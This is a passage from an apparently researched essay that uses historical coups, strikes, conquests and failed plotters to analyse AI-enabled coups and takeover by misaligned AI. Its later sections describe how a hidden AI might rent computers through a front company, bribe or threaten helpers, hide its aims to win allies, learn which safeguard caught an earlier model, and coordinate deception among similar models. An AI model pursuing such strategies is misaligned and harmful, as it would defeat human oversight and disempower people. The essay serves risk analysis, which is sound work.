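Chenoweth is also known for the "3.5% rule", the observation that every campaign in the original data with active participation from at least 3.5% of the population succeeded. Chenoweth later identified two exceptions. A revolt in Brunei in 1962 failed with about 4% of the population taking part, and an uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed with more than 6%. Bahrain's ruling family is Sunni, while most of the protesters were Shia. The family could suppress the uprising without the protesters' cooperation because it had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities, including foreign ones, and because Saudi and other Gulf forces came to its aid.

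Few campaigns now come near 3.5%. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth thinks the success rate has fallen more because campaigns are smaller and tend to hold demonstrations instead of strikes than because rulers have become cleverer. Rulers do seem to have learned some tactics, though, such as infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence.

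These percentages suggest that refusal often works against rulers who need a society's cooperation, but that its success rate can fall sharply within a few decades. They don't measure a strike's chance of defeating a new usurper, because most of the campaigns opposed established governments or colonial powers.

### What if machines could do the work?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation. Their report is about people who use AI to seize power, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. It considers AI systems that outperform top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers.

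Like Sharp's, the argument starts from the point that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. If AI systems that obey one person could do all these jobs, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone. There would be no human soldiers to refuse to fire, and a general strike would stop nothing essential. The new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

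Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup could succeed before the whole army is automated. A few battalions have been enough for some past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. The authors expect military competition to push governments towards autonomous weapons, and a crisis to weaken the checks on who commands them. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

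If AI had been able to do these jobs, Kapp could have used machines to run the waterworks and type his decrees, and the generals in Algiers would not have had to rely on conscripts with radios. The argument is convincing for a society that has automated nearly all of this work, but it is less clear what would happen before then. If AI systems replaced most workers but still needed a few specialists, those specialists might have more power to stop everything than the twelve million strikers had, but they would also be easier to bribe, threaten or guard.

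One proposed remedy is to have AI systems provide the check that people's refusal once did. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and governments would buy military systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single person could direct enough of them to seize power. A military AI system that refused an illegal order would then do what the South Korean commander did. This could work against a human usurper, but it offers much less protection against a misaligned AI system, because that system has already failed to adopt the aims its developers intended. If someone used secretly misaligned systems to stage a coup, the systems might later seize power for themselves.

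### What a misaligned AI system would still need

A misaligned AI system currently depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so people could in principle defeat it by refusing to provide these. But such a refusal would differ from the 1920 strike in several ways.

People can refuse to work for a usurper only if they know they are working for one. The strikers knew that Kapp had seized power and that their work would help him. A hidden AI system could rent computers through a company that looked ordinary, and the engineers who kept those computers running would have no reason to stop.

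A usurper also doesn't need everyone's cooperation. Running a data centre takes far fewer people than running a country, and in 1920 some officials served Kapp willingly. An AI system with money could pay its helpers well, and one that controlled weapons could threaten them. Sharp would point out that the helpers rely on many others for food, fuel and spare parts, but those suppliers would have to find out where their products were going and agree to withhold them.

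A strike also hurts the strikers. When Brecht telephoned his brother on the morning of the putsch, his brother said he would fill the bathtub, because he knew from experience that a strike could cut off the water. If a misaligned system ran in a few known data centres, grid operators could cut power to those buildings alone. If it had spread to ordinary computers everywhere, they might have to cut power to homes and hospitals as well. People would find this harder to bear the more they relied on AI systems for payments, transport or medical care.

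How soon a refusal would matter depends on what people withheld.

| What people withhold | When the system would feel it | What would show that it no longer needed them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Within seconds, or when the fuel for backup generators ran out | Robots operate and repair power stations and lines, even after storms, with nobody on site |
| Repairs | Over weeks or months, as cooling systems, cables and other parts failed | A large data centre runs for a year while robots find and replace every failed part |
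| New chips | Over years, because existing chips keep working | Robots run chip factories and also supply their machines, chemicals and spare parts |

This kind of independence is better measured by how long the whole operation can continue without human help, through the full range of things that go wrong, than by the share of work that machines do. Suppose robots did 95% of the work of running a data centre and its power supply, and people did the rest. If people only cleaned the offices, their refusal to work would hardly matter, but if nobody else could replace a failed transformer, it would shut the site down after the first serious fault.

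For the same reason, a robot that does one factory job reliably is only weak evidence that dependence on human workers is ending. Power lines come down in awkward places, and old equipment fails in ways nobody planned for. Tests would be more informative if they took place at ordinary sites, included rare faults and counted every time a person stepped in.

Cheap robots would not be enough either, if people still made them. A robot that costs $1 an hour leaves its owner dependent on the workers who mine the metals, build the motors and repair the machine tools. To do without those workers, a population of robots has to replace itself. Suppose a robot works for L hours before it wears out, and spends a share m of that time keeping the power supply and computers running. If building a replacement, including all its parts and materials, takes h hours of robot labour, the population can maintain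 itself only if

L(1 − m) ≥ h.

If a machine worked for 20,000 hours and spent half of them on upkeep, it would have at most 10,000 hours to build its replacement. These figures are only illustrative, and researchers would need to measure the real ones. The hours needed to build a replacement must include work across the whole supply chain, because a single part that only people can make would eventually stop production.

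A system could become dangerous well before it reached that point. If its existing chips would last several years, it would not need a chip factory when it attempted a takeover. It would need enough control over electricity and repairs, through robots or human helpers, to outlast the people who refused to work for it, and enough time to automate the remaining work.

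## When has a small force gone on to take everything?

Small invading forces have occasionally taken over far larger societies within a few years. More recently, insurgents in Afghanistan and Syria who had been contained for years won in less than two weeks. These cases are the best historical evidence for the view that a limited AI success could grow into a takeover. In most of them, the victors depended heavily on people who joined them or chose not to fight them.

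### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The best-known argument from such cases is in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020), an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI system could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. They thought it would have to start with the resources of a major state or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while.

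| Commander | Usual or initial force | Opponents | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec empire, with several million people | A little over two years to take the capital |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, which was much larger | About a year to take the capital, 40 years to end resistance |
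| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, from 1506 | About 1,000 soldiers | Port cities and empires, some with more cannons | About seven years, by Kokotajlo's account |

On his march to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés gathered allies who resented Aztec rule. There he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. His expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large as his to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

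Pizarro approached the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, with promises of peace, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. For months the Spaniards gave orders through their prisoner. They later killed him and allied with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. Albuquerque had the narrower aim of seizing the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean trade.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly with only a modest advantage in technology and strategy. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the region's resources, knew little about it at first and often fought each other. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to face everyone at once. This resembles the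 cascades that decide coups, except that an outsider starts it.

As an example of where this matters, Kokotajlo has also cited Carlsmith's fifth premise, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment. He thinks Carlsmith's 40% probability for that step is too low.

### How much did disease matter?

In a reply to the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections new to the Americas, and Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Kokotajlo answered that an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would still have been about a thousand times the size of the invading force. Another reader suggested that their underlying disagreement was about how much such a loss weakens a state. It might remove 90% of the state's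 power, or nearly all of it if the chain of command collapses.

The evidence from Mexico supports a position between the two. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, finds that smallpox arrived in April or May 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, who by then had been in Mexico for a year and had already captured the emperor. McCaa rejects both the claim that half the population died in this first epidemic and the historian Francis Brooks's claim that it was mild. Nobody can establish the exact share who died, but the estimates McCaa takes seriously run from about a fifth to a third.

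Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, but its political effects helped him. Cuitlahuac, the Aztec ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, died of it after 80 days in power. New rulers usually raided subject towns to secure their obedience, but his young successor had no time to do this. Cortés won over many of these towns one at a time, often by diplomacy. He also reported that native communities asked him to choose successors for chiefs who had died, though he was writing to the Spanish king to justify his actions.

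An epidemic that kills a third of a population can evidently do much more than a third of the damage needed to destroy its government. Kokotajlo first responded to Barnett by limiting the essay's conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew the limit after reading three histories. The two American cases still seem to fit that limit. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and his heir and helped start a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Albuquerque had no such help from disease, but he also conquered much less territory.

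### How modest was the advantage?

Kokotajlo may also have understated the Spaniards' technological lead. One reader quoted a military historian who thinks Native American military technology was thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia. On this view, any one of horses, steel, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would probably have been enough to defeat the American empires. The historian also thinks Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean.

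In the talk, Kokotajlo replied to a similar point by noting that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards also came close to being wiped out several times, but they had a large lead in some kinds of fighting. An AI system might likewise need a large lead in only a few areas, such as hacking, and could be unremarkable in others.

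The Spaniards also had more relevant experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro had learned from Cortés how useful a captured emperor could be. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, so the same tactic worked on them. Kokotajlo contrasts this with Japan in the 1850s, where the Dutch had warned the government that an American fleet was coming and the ruler stayed well away from the Americans. Japan then modernised without being conquered, though Kokotajlo doubts that the warning was the main reason.

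The historian Matthew Restall emphasises in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that many thousands of native and black fighters fought alongside the Spaniards and vastly outnumbered them. Native people saw the war in Mexico as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan.

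Restall's account makes the conquest less impressive as a military feat, because a huge coalition defeated the Aztecs. But it also makes the precedent more worrying, because the Spaniards were the smallest member of that coalition and ended up in charge of it. They later broke their treaties with their allies.

The Spaniards took control slowly, ruling for years through local elites and existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In Peru, their puppet emperor, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of reinforcements, but he failed to retake Cuzco. A slow conquest gives the defeated more chances to recover, but they may lose any realistic chance of expelling the invaders long before the invaders control every village.

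### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo predicted from the stories of Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third success of the same kind, and found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. But anyone who searches for successes will probably find one, however many failures there were. When a listener asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Several failures were more informative than that:

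- In 1517, two years before Cortés landed, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba reached Yucatán with about 110 men. Maya warriors killed about half of them, and he died of his wounds.
- In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico, eight years later.
- In 1539, Hernando de Soto landed in Florida with more than 600 men. He died in 1542, and only about half of his men got out.
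- In 1521 and 1522, Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese off southern China.

Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo's statement that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513 therefore overstates his progress.

De Soto's failure is the most revealing because he shared many of the advantages of Pizarro and Cortés. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, started with more men than either of them, had similar weapons, and faced people just as vulnerable to European diseases. But he found no empire whose ruler he could capture and whose tribute he could collect. The Maya, who lived in many small states, also held out much longer than the Aztecs. The Spaniards took about 20 years to subdue northern Yucatán, and the last Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697. Divisions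 among defenders help an invader find allies, but a society without a central government is harder to take over.

The successes show that a conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone else combined. We can't use them to estimate how often weaker forces win, because nobody has a complete list of the failures. They are therefore a reason to reject a probability near zero for Carlsmith's fifth premise, but they are little help in choosing between his 40% and the superforecasters' 5%.

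### Afghanistan, August 2021

The Taliban captured 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days, starting on 6 August 2021. The fullest account is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan forces and given them 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles. According to The National Interest's *Inspector General Blames Trump’s Taliban Deal for Afghan Collapse*, the government had 300,000 troops on paper.

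Many of those troops did not exist. Corrupt officials had invented "ghost" soldiers and police to collect their pay. Shortly before the collapse, an official who thought 14,000 police were defending the city of Kandahar reportedly learned that there were 700.

Many of the real soldiers surrendered by agreement. Village elders and officials said that 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrendered in May 2021 after private talks with the Taliban. The Taliban typically spared soldiers who handed over their weapons and let them go home. Each surrender made the next more likely, and the Taliban publicised their gains to persuade the remaining troops that resistance was pointless. By the time President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved.

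The loss of American support explains much of this. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw, without including the Afghan government in the talks. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, but far fewer after the agreement. When foreign contractors left in 2021, the Afghan air force, which the army depended on for supplies, lost much of its maintenance. General Sami Sadat said the agreement had put the average soldier into "survival mode".

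SIGAR's 2022 interim report called the American withdrawal the most important single factor in the collapse. Former Afghan commanders had a reason to agree, since this shifted blame away from them, but events in 2015 support the same conclusion. That year the Taliban captured the provincial capital of Kunduz, and an army corps collapsed in Helmand province. The United States sent special forces and aircraft, and the government recovered lost territory. The Taliban went on to take the whole country only when no one intervened to reverse their gains.

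Ghani's fear of rivals made matters worse. According to the Afghanistan scholar Thomas Barfield, he removed capable generals because he feared a coup. His government also gave little support to the regional leaders who had fought the Taliban in the 1990s, partly because it feared that arming them would start a civil war. One of these leaders was Dostum, the general who had changed sides in 1992. This time, he and the other northern leaders fled.

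The Taliban's rapid final advance was only the end of a long conflict. They had fought for 20 years, survived in the countryside and spent the months before August taking rural districts. By then they were also a large movement. The case shows how quickly a contained force can win once containment fails, but it is weak evidence of how a tiny group might grow.

### Syria, November and December 2024

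Syria's front lines had barely moved since March 2020, when Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that had once belonged to al-Qaeda, controlled much of the north-western province of Idlib. It used the lull to train its fighters, bring other rebel groups under a joint command and build drones.

On 27 November 2024, HTS and its allies began an offensive towards Aleppo, Syria's second city, and had taken most of it by 30 November. They captured Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, when President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. His family had ruled for more than 50 years, and he had survived 13 years of civil war.

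Assad had survived the 2010s because Russia sent aircraft and Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah sent ground forces. By late 2024, Russia was heavily committed in Ukraine, and Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders. Russia still bombed the rebels, but no large ground force arrived to help Assad. His soldiers were badly paid, and many were conscripts. He ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, after Aleppo had fallen.

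The rebels offered safety to soldiers who surrendered and to religious minorities who feared them. Leaders in Salamiyah, a town with a large Ismaili Muslim community, let them in without a fight. In the southern province of Daraa, army officers reportedly agreed to withdraw in return for safe passage to Damascus. Rebels in the south, some of whom had made peace with the government, took up arms again and reached Damascus before HTS did.

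The army fought for several days around Hama, so its collapse was not automatic. But once Hama fell, soldiers further south had good reason to expect defeat and little reason to die for a government its allies could no longer save. HTS did not win the whole country at once, because Kurdish-led forces still held the north-east.

### Which of these conditions could an AI system meet?

In all five successful cases, the defenders failed to act together. This condition would probably be the easiest for an AI system to meet, because governments and AI companies already compete with each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, dividing the industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain market size, the firms keep racing even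 though they would expect success to leave them worse off. This theoretical result concerns how well prepared people would be, but it does not show that any of them would side with an AI system.

The winners also had local allies, or at least opponents willing to stand aside. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, could support him without wanting Spanish rule, as long as they preferred an alliance with him to domination by the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans with AI advisers and other humans, in which the advisers become the real rulers of the winning side.

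Surrender deals would be harder for an AI system to copy. Afghan and Syrian soldiers could go home after losing the war, but people who believed that an AI system meant to disempower nearly everyone wouldn't expect that, so they would have more reason to keep fighting. To get such deals, the system would have to hide its aims or act through a human group whose promises people trusted. People would only need to believe those promises until the system had won, as the Spaniards' allies believed theirs until the Spaniards had won.

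A decisive point to seize looks like the hardest condition to meet. Cortés and Pizarro captured emperors, and the Taliban and HTS won when they reached the capital. The world has no ruler or capital whose capture would give control of everything else, so an AI system that seized one government might, like de Soto, still have many separate societies to defeat. This protection would be weaker if most governments and armies came to depend on the same few AI models or data centres, because whoever controlled those could disrupt many countries at once.

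Finally, each gain gave the winners something to use in the next fight. Cortés gained warriors, while the Taliban and HTS gained weapons and a reputation for winning. An AI system could put stolen money and computers to work within hours, much faster than Cortés could negotiate an alliance. But Cortés's side grew at least 160-fold in two years because whole armies joined it, with their own leaders, weapons and food. To grow this way, an AI system would have to win over people who already controlled forces and supplies.

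## What follows a failed attempt?

Defeating one attempt doesn't end the danger. Countries that have had a coup are more likely to have another, and a few plotters who failed completely came to power later by a different route. But a ruler who survives an attempt learns who the opponents are and gains an excuse to remove them. Whether repeated attempts eventually succeed depends on which side learns more from each failure.

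### The coup trap

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They found that coups were more likely in poor countries, and that one coup made further coups more likely, a pattern researchers call the coup trap. One coup might lead to another by making the country poorer. They allowed for this but found little sign that coups slowed income growth, so the first coup seemed to raise the risk in some other way.

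That study looked at governments that coups had overthrown, so it doesn't show directly what a failed attempt does. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, also counted failures, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, with 465 coup attempts. Earlier researchers had proposed about a hundred causes of coups and often controlled for different factors, which made it easy to find support for a favourite theory. Gassebner and colleagues therefore tested 66 of these factors in over three million regressions, each with a different combination of the others. A factor passed if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

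Most factors, including income per person and democracy, did not reliably predict coup attempts, but previous attempts and slow economic growth did. However, some countries may have lasting weaknesses that cause both their first coup and their later ones. When Gassebner and colleagues compared each country only with itself at other times, having had any earlier attempt no longer reliably predicted another. That comparison makes such an effect hard to detect, because a country can have its first coup attempt only once. The time since the last attempt still helped to predict the next one in most of these regressions. So the coup trap is probably real, though lasting weaknesses may explain part of it. The researchers stress that they found correlations, not causes.

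A coup attempt could make another more likely by showing other officers that people will join one. *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq 2026) describes something similar, based on more than 320 coup attempts in 18 countries between 1900 and 2014, slightly under half of which removed the president. In countries caught in the trap, people widely expect an unpopular president to fall soon, and plotters take advantage of what Lehoucq calls this "atmosphere of crisis". In terms of the coordination game, officers start out half expecting each other to change sides.

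Six of these countries escaped. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated a way out through elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged their rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships.

### What rulers do after surviving

*Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson 2018) compares how severely leaders punished failed plotters with how long they then stayed in office. Authoritarian leaders who carried out harsher purges lasted longer, which suggests that purges help them keep power. Purges didn't lengthen democratic leaders' time in office, and changes in military spending didn't lengthen either group's.

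Leaders have a good opportunity to purge just after a failed coup. Normally, a dictator who dismisses powerful officers risks provoking the coup he fears. Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that a coup attempt temporarily leaves the elite less able to coordinate against the ruler. Data on 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003 support this argument. In Libya, for example, Muammar Gaddafi at first shared power with a council of twelve officers. After some of them tried to overthrow him in 1975, he cut the council to five members, and two years later he abolished it.

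It is less certain that purges cause rulers to last longer, since a leader strong enough to carry out a severe purge might have lasted anyway. Gassebner and colleagues found that purges were among the few robust predictors of further coup attempts. This may be because rulers purge when they sense danger, but a purge can also provoke a coup attempt, because officers who expect to be purged anyway have little reason to stay loyal.

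Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) conclude in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* that a failed coup usually pushes a country further along the path it was already on, because it exposes the ruler's opponents and provides a pretext for removing them. An earlier study by Thyne and Powell had found that a failed coup roughly doubled the chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy within three years. Powell and colleagues re-examined the 13 transitions behind this result. In six of them a successful coup had also taken place recently, and in five more the ruler had fallen in some other way. That leaves Zambia and Madagascar as cases where the ruler opened up the political system after a failed coup, and Madagascar's ruler had apparently begun reforms before the attempt.

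### Turkey after 2016

Turkey's 2016 coup attempt collapsed overnight when most of the armed forces refused to join. Within a week, parliament approved a state of emergency that lasted two years. *The failed coup and Turkey’s path towards autocracy* (Aydın, 2026) reports that the government dismissed around 130,000 public employees and closed 131 media companies, and that 4,000 judges and prosecutors lost their posts. The authorities detained or arrested about 390,000 people between 2016 and 2025, according to official figures in *How the 2016 coup attempt changed Turkey for good* (Ünveren and Solaker, 2026). Opposition parties say the purge went far beyond the movement the government blamed for the coup attempt.

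In April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave most executive power to the president. In *The Urge to Purge* (2018), Easton and Siverson used their earlier research to forecast that Erdoğan would probably stay in office until 2026. He was still president in July 2026. One correct forecast is weak evidence for their method, but the coup attempt left Erdoğan stronger.

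Erdoğan's control had limits, and it hurt the economy. The opposition won the mayoral elections in Istanbul and Ankara in 2019 and 2024, although many of its politicians now face prosecution. Aydın notes that average growth fell from 6.5% a year in the five years before the coup attempt to 3.5% in the five years after it, and blames weaker institutions. The later period includes the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, so institutions can't explain the whole difference.

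### Three plotters who came back

**Adolf Hitler.** In November 1923, Hitler tried to seize power in Munich and march on Berlin. The police stopped about 2,000 of his followers in a gunfight that killed 14 Nazis and four officers. A court convicted him of high treason but gave him the lightest sentence it could, five years with the possibility of parole, and he left prison in December 1924. Linder's *The 1924 Trial of Adolf Hitler (the "Beer Hall Putsch Trial")* recounts how a sympathetic judge let him use the trial as a platform, which made him better known.

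Hitler also kept followers such as Hermann Göring and Heinrich Himmler. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)*, he concluded that he could not overthrow the republic by force without the army and police, and decided to use elections to destroy it from within. The authorities lifted their ban on his party in 1925 because he had publicly promised to act legally. The party broke through in the 1930 elections, and he became chancellor in 1933.

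**Fidel Castro.** On 26 July 1953, Castro led about 150 lightly armed people against the Moncada Barracks in Santiago de Cuba, hoping to start an uprising against the dictator Fulgencio Batista. The attack failed, and soldiers tortured many of the prisoners and murdered some. Castro survived because the local archbishop had obtained a guarantee that he would not be killed, according to PBS's *Castro's Failed Coup*. He defended himself at a trial that made him famous, and the judges sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

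Batista freed Castro in 1955 along with other political prisoners. Castro went to Mexico, gathered more exiles and sailed back to Cuba in late 1956 with a force of 82. *List of Wars* records that Batista's forces killed or captured all but 12 of them in the first fighting. Castro still believed in armed struggle, but he now fought as a guerrilla from the mountains instead of storming a large garrison. Batista fled at the start of 1959.

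In February 1992, Lieutenant Colonel **Hugo Chávez** led a coup attempt against Venezuela's elected president, Carlos Andrés Pérez. At least 14 people died before Chávez surrendered on live television, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Failed Coup That Changed Our World* (2022). Navy and air force officers led a second failed attempt that November. The Inter Press Service reports that the rebels won support from the public and the media while in prison. A new president released them in March 1994.

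Chávez then turned to elections. Former US president Jimmy Carter observed in *Visit to Venezuela* that by 1998 the two main parties were so discredited that only independent candidates had a real chance. Chávez won that December. A year later, voters approved a new constitution that gave the president more power and a longer term, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Venezuela's Chavez Era*.

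All three men survived, kept some of their followers, gained fame, and were free within about two years. They also learned from their mistakes and changed their methods, but none could have won without a government that was losing support for other reasons.

These three cases show that a failed plotter can remain dangerous, but not that most do. People remember them because they are unusual. Powell and Thyne counted 230 failed coups between 1950 and 2010, and few people could name more than a handful of the leaders. Only Chávez's attempt would be in that count, since Castro and Hitler attacked from outside the state and Hitler's attempt came before 1950. To estimate how often failed plotters return, we would need to follow all of them, including those who died in prison or gave up politics.

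### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even unlikely successes become likely if there are enough attempts. If each of n attempts has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 64%. That figure changes greatly if each failure alters the odds of the next attempt. Every case in the table starts at 5%.

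| After each failure, the next attempt's chance | Total after 5 attempts | Total after 20 attempts | Total with no limit on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 9.4% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Falls by a tenth | 19% | 36% | 40% |
| Stays the same | 23% | 64% | 100% |
| Rises by a tenth | 27% | 96% | 100% |

If defenders learn enough to halve the chance of success with each attempt, the total chance that any attempt succeeds stays just under 10%, however many attempts there are. Slower learning still limits the total, but at a much higher level. If challengers learn faster than defenders, even a small improvement with each attempt makes an eventual success almost certain. The number of attempts therefore matters less than whether defenders learn faster than challengers.

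The 64% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 95% chance our defences would stop every attempt and a 5% chance they would stop none. The first attempt still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is also 5%, because they all succeed or fail for the same reason. Each failure should then make us more confident in our defences, as long as later challengers are no stronger than earlier ones.

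Coup plotters and governments both learn from other people's experience as well as their own. In allAfrica, Ben Hammou and Powell argue that plotters wait for signals that a coup is worth the risk, and that Africa's recent plotters have seen the public support military takeovers and other countries do little to punish them. But some governments that faced imitators of Egypt's 1952 coup were better prepared, and Britain and the United States helped to protect friendly monarchies. Neither side has gained a clear advantage over the long run. The success rate has stayed near one half for decades, but attempts have become much rarer, so fewer governments fall.

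### After a failed AI attempt

An AI system whose attempt failed would often be left with less than Hitler, Castro or Chávez had after theirs. If it had not copied itself elsewhere, its developer could delete or retrain every copy of the model, a more thorough purge than any dictator has managed. But retraining might only teach the system to avoid the behaviour that gave it away, and purging one model would not prevent a later model built by similar methods from making its own attempt.

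The next model after a failed attempt may be more capable and may have read about the failure. Companies and journalists publish detailed accounts of AI incidents, and developers train new models on large amounts of published text. A later system could therefore learn which safeguard caught an earlier one without sharing any memories with it. Developers could remove such accounts from the training data, but a model that can search the web might still find them. Keeping the accounts secret would also prevent other companies from learning how to stop similar attempts.

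Defenders can learn quickly too. In the simulation of the 2026 PyPI incident described earlier, two newer models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Claude Mythos 5. But the simulation measured how often a model behaves recklessly in one situation, not how likely a takeover is to succeed.

The total risk depends on both how often systems try to take over and how likely they are to succeed. Suppose developers halve the chance that each new generation attempts a takeover, but each generation is twice as likely to succeed if it tries. The two changes cancel out, so if the chance of a successful takeover started at 5% per generation, it would stay there. The risk over twenty generations would again be 64%, even though attempts had become rarer.

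## How do AI systems differ from human plotters?

Human plotters can be in only one place at a time, usually fear prison or death, and depend on comrades who might expose the plot. AI systems may not have some of these weaknesses. But their developers can read their reasoning, retrain them and switch them off, which no ruler has been able to do with an army.

### Would AI systems inform on each other?

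Human plots often fail because a member informs on the others or loses the will to continue. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Joseph Carlsmith disagreed about whether AI systems would betray each other in the same way. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) contains Aschenbrenner's comments on Carlsmith's report, along with Carlsmith's replies.

Aschenbrenner expected that in a world with many AI systems, the systems would keep each other in check much as people and organisations do. China has 1.4 billion people and a huge military, and Amazon has a great deal of power, but competitors and laws constrain them both. To disempower humanity, the AI systems would all have to be misaligned in a similar way and work together from the start to deceive people. That would leave many opportunities for one of them to fail visibly or expose the others. Some would also be built to oppose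 each other. For example, the American and Chinese militaries would each build AI systems to fight the other's, and it would take an extreme failure for those systems to cooperate.

Carlsmith replied by separating three possibilities:

- Many systems could be misaligned at once. Carlsmith found this very plausible because the failures would have a common cause. If nobody has worked out how to make such systems safe, everyone who builds one will build an unsafe one.
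- Many systems could deceive people at once. Carlsmith expected a lot of deception if misalignment was widespread, but not because the systems had agreed on it.
- The systems could actively work together. Carlsmith thought this was possible, but the argument didn't depend on it.

Systems that compete with each other could still push humans aside. Carlsmith imagined several powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold each other in check while humans became too weak to compete with any of them. European empires likewise fought each other for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves.

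Carlsmith agreed that it would help if one AI system truthfully exposed another, and thought people should try to reward this. But he called it a temporary fix at best, because the systems would still be misaligned. Setting one misaligned system to fight another would tempt people to give their own system more resources and freedom to help it win. Still, if AI progress was gradual, he expected complicated bargaining between humans and various AI systems, and found that more comforting than a single AI bloc.

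Carlsmith is right that AI systems can share a flaw without sharing a plan. But his reply works best for a gradual loss of control. Aschenbrenner's objection is stronger for a sudden seizure of power by many systems, because that would need coordination, or at least silence from the systems that knew about it.

### How alike would the systems be?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects the most advanced AI systems to be very similar to one another. A company may run many copies of one model and give each some extra training for its job, and Hubinger thinks this training would mostly leave any misaligned aims in place. Companies also copy each other's methods, and similar training tends to produce similar unintended aims. If a company uses a misaligned model to help build the next one, the old model could pass on its aims. Hubinger concludes that misaligned systems could wait for the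 best moment and then all act at once.

One critic replied that training for different jobs might give the systems quite different aims. The critic added that even identical agents can conflict, because each may care about itself. Two copies that each want to control the same computer have the same aim in one sense, but only one can achieve it. Hubinger accepted that AI systems may have such self-centred aims, but still expected copies to cooperate fairly well.

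They also disagreed about how much similarity would reduce the chance of a warning. The critic listed five ways in which people might find out that AI systems were deceiving them:

1. A very incompetent system does something that makes the danger obvious.
2. A misaligned system carries out a deceptive plan badly and gets caught.
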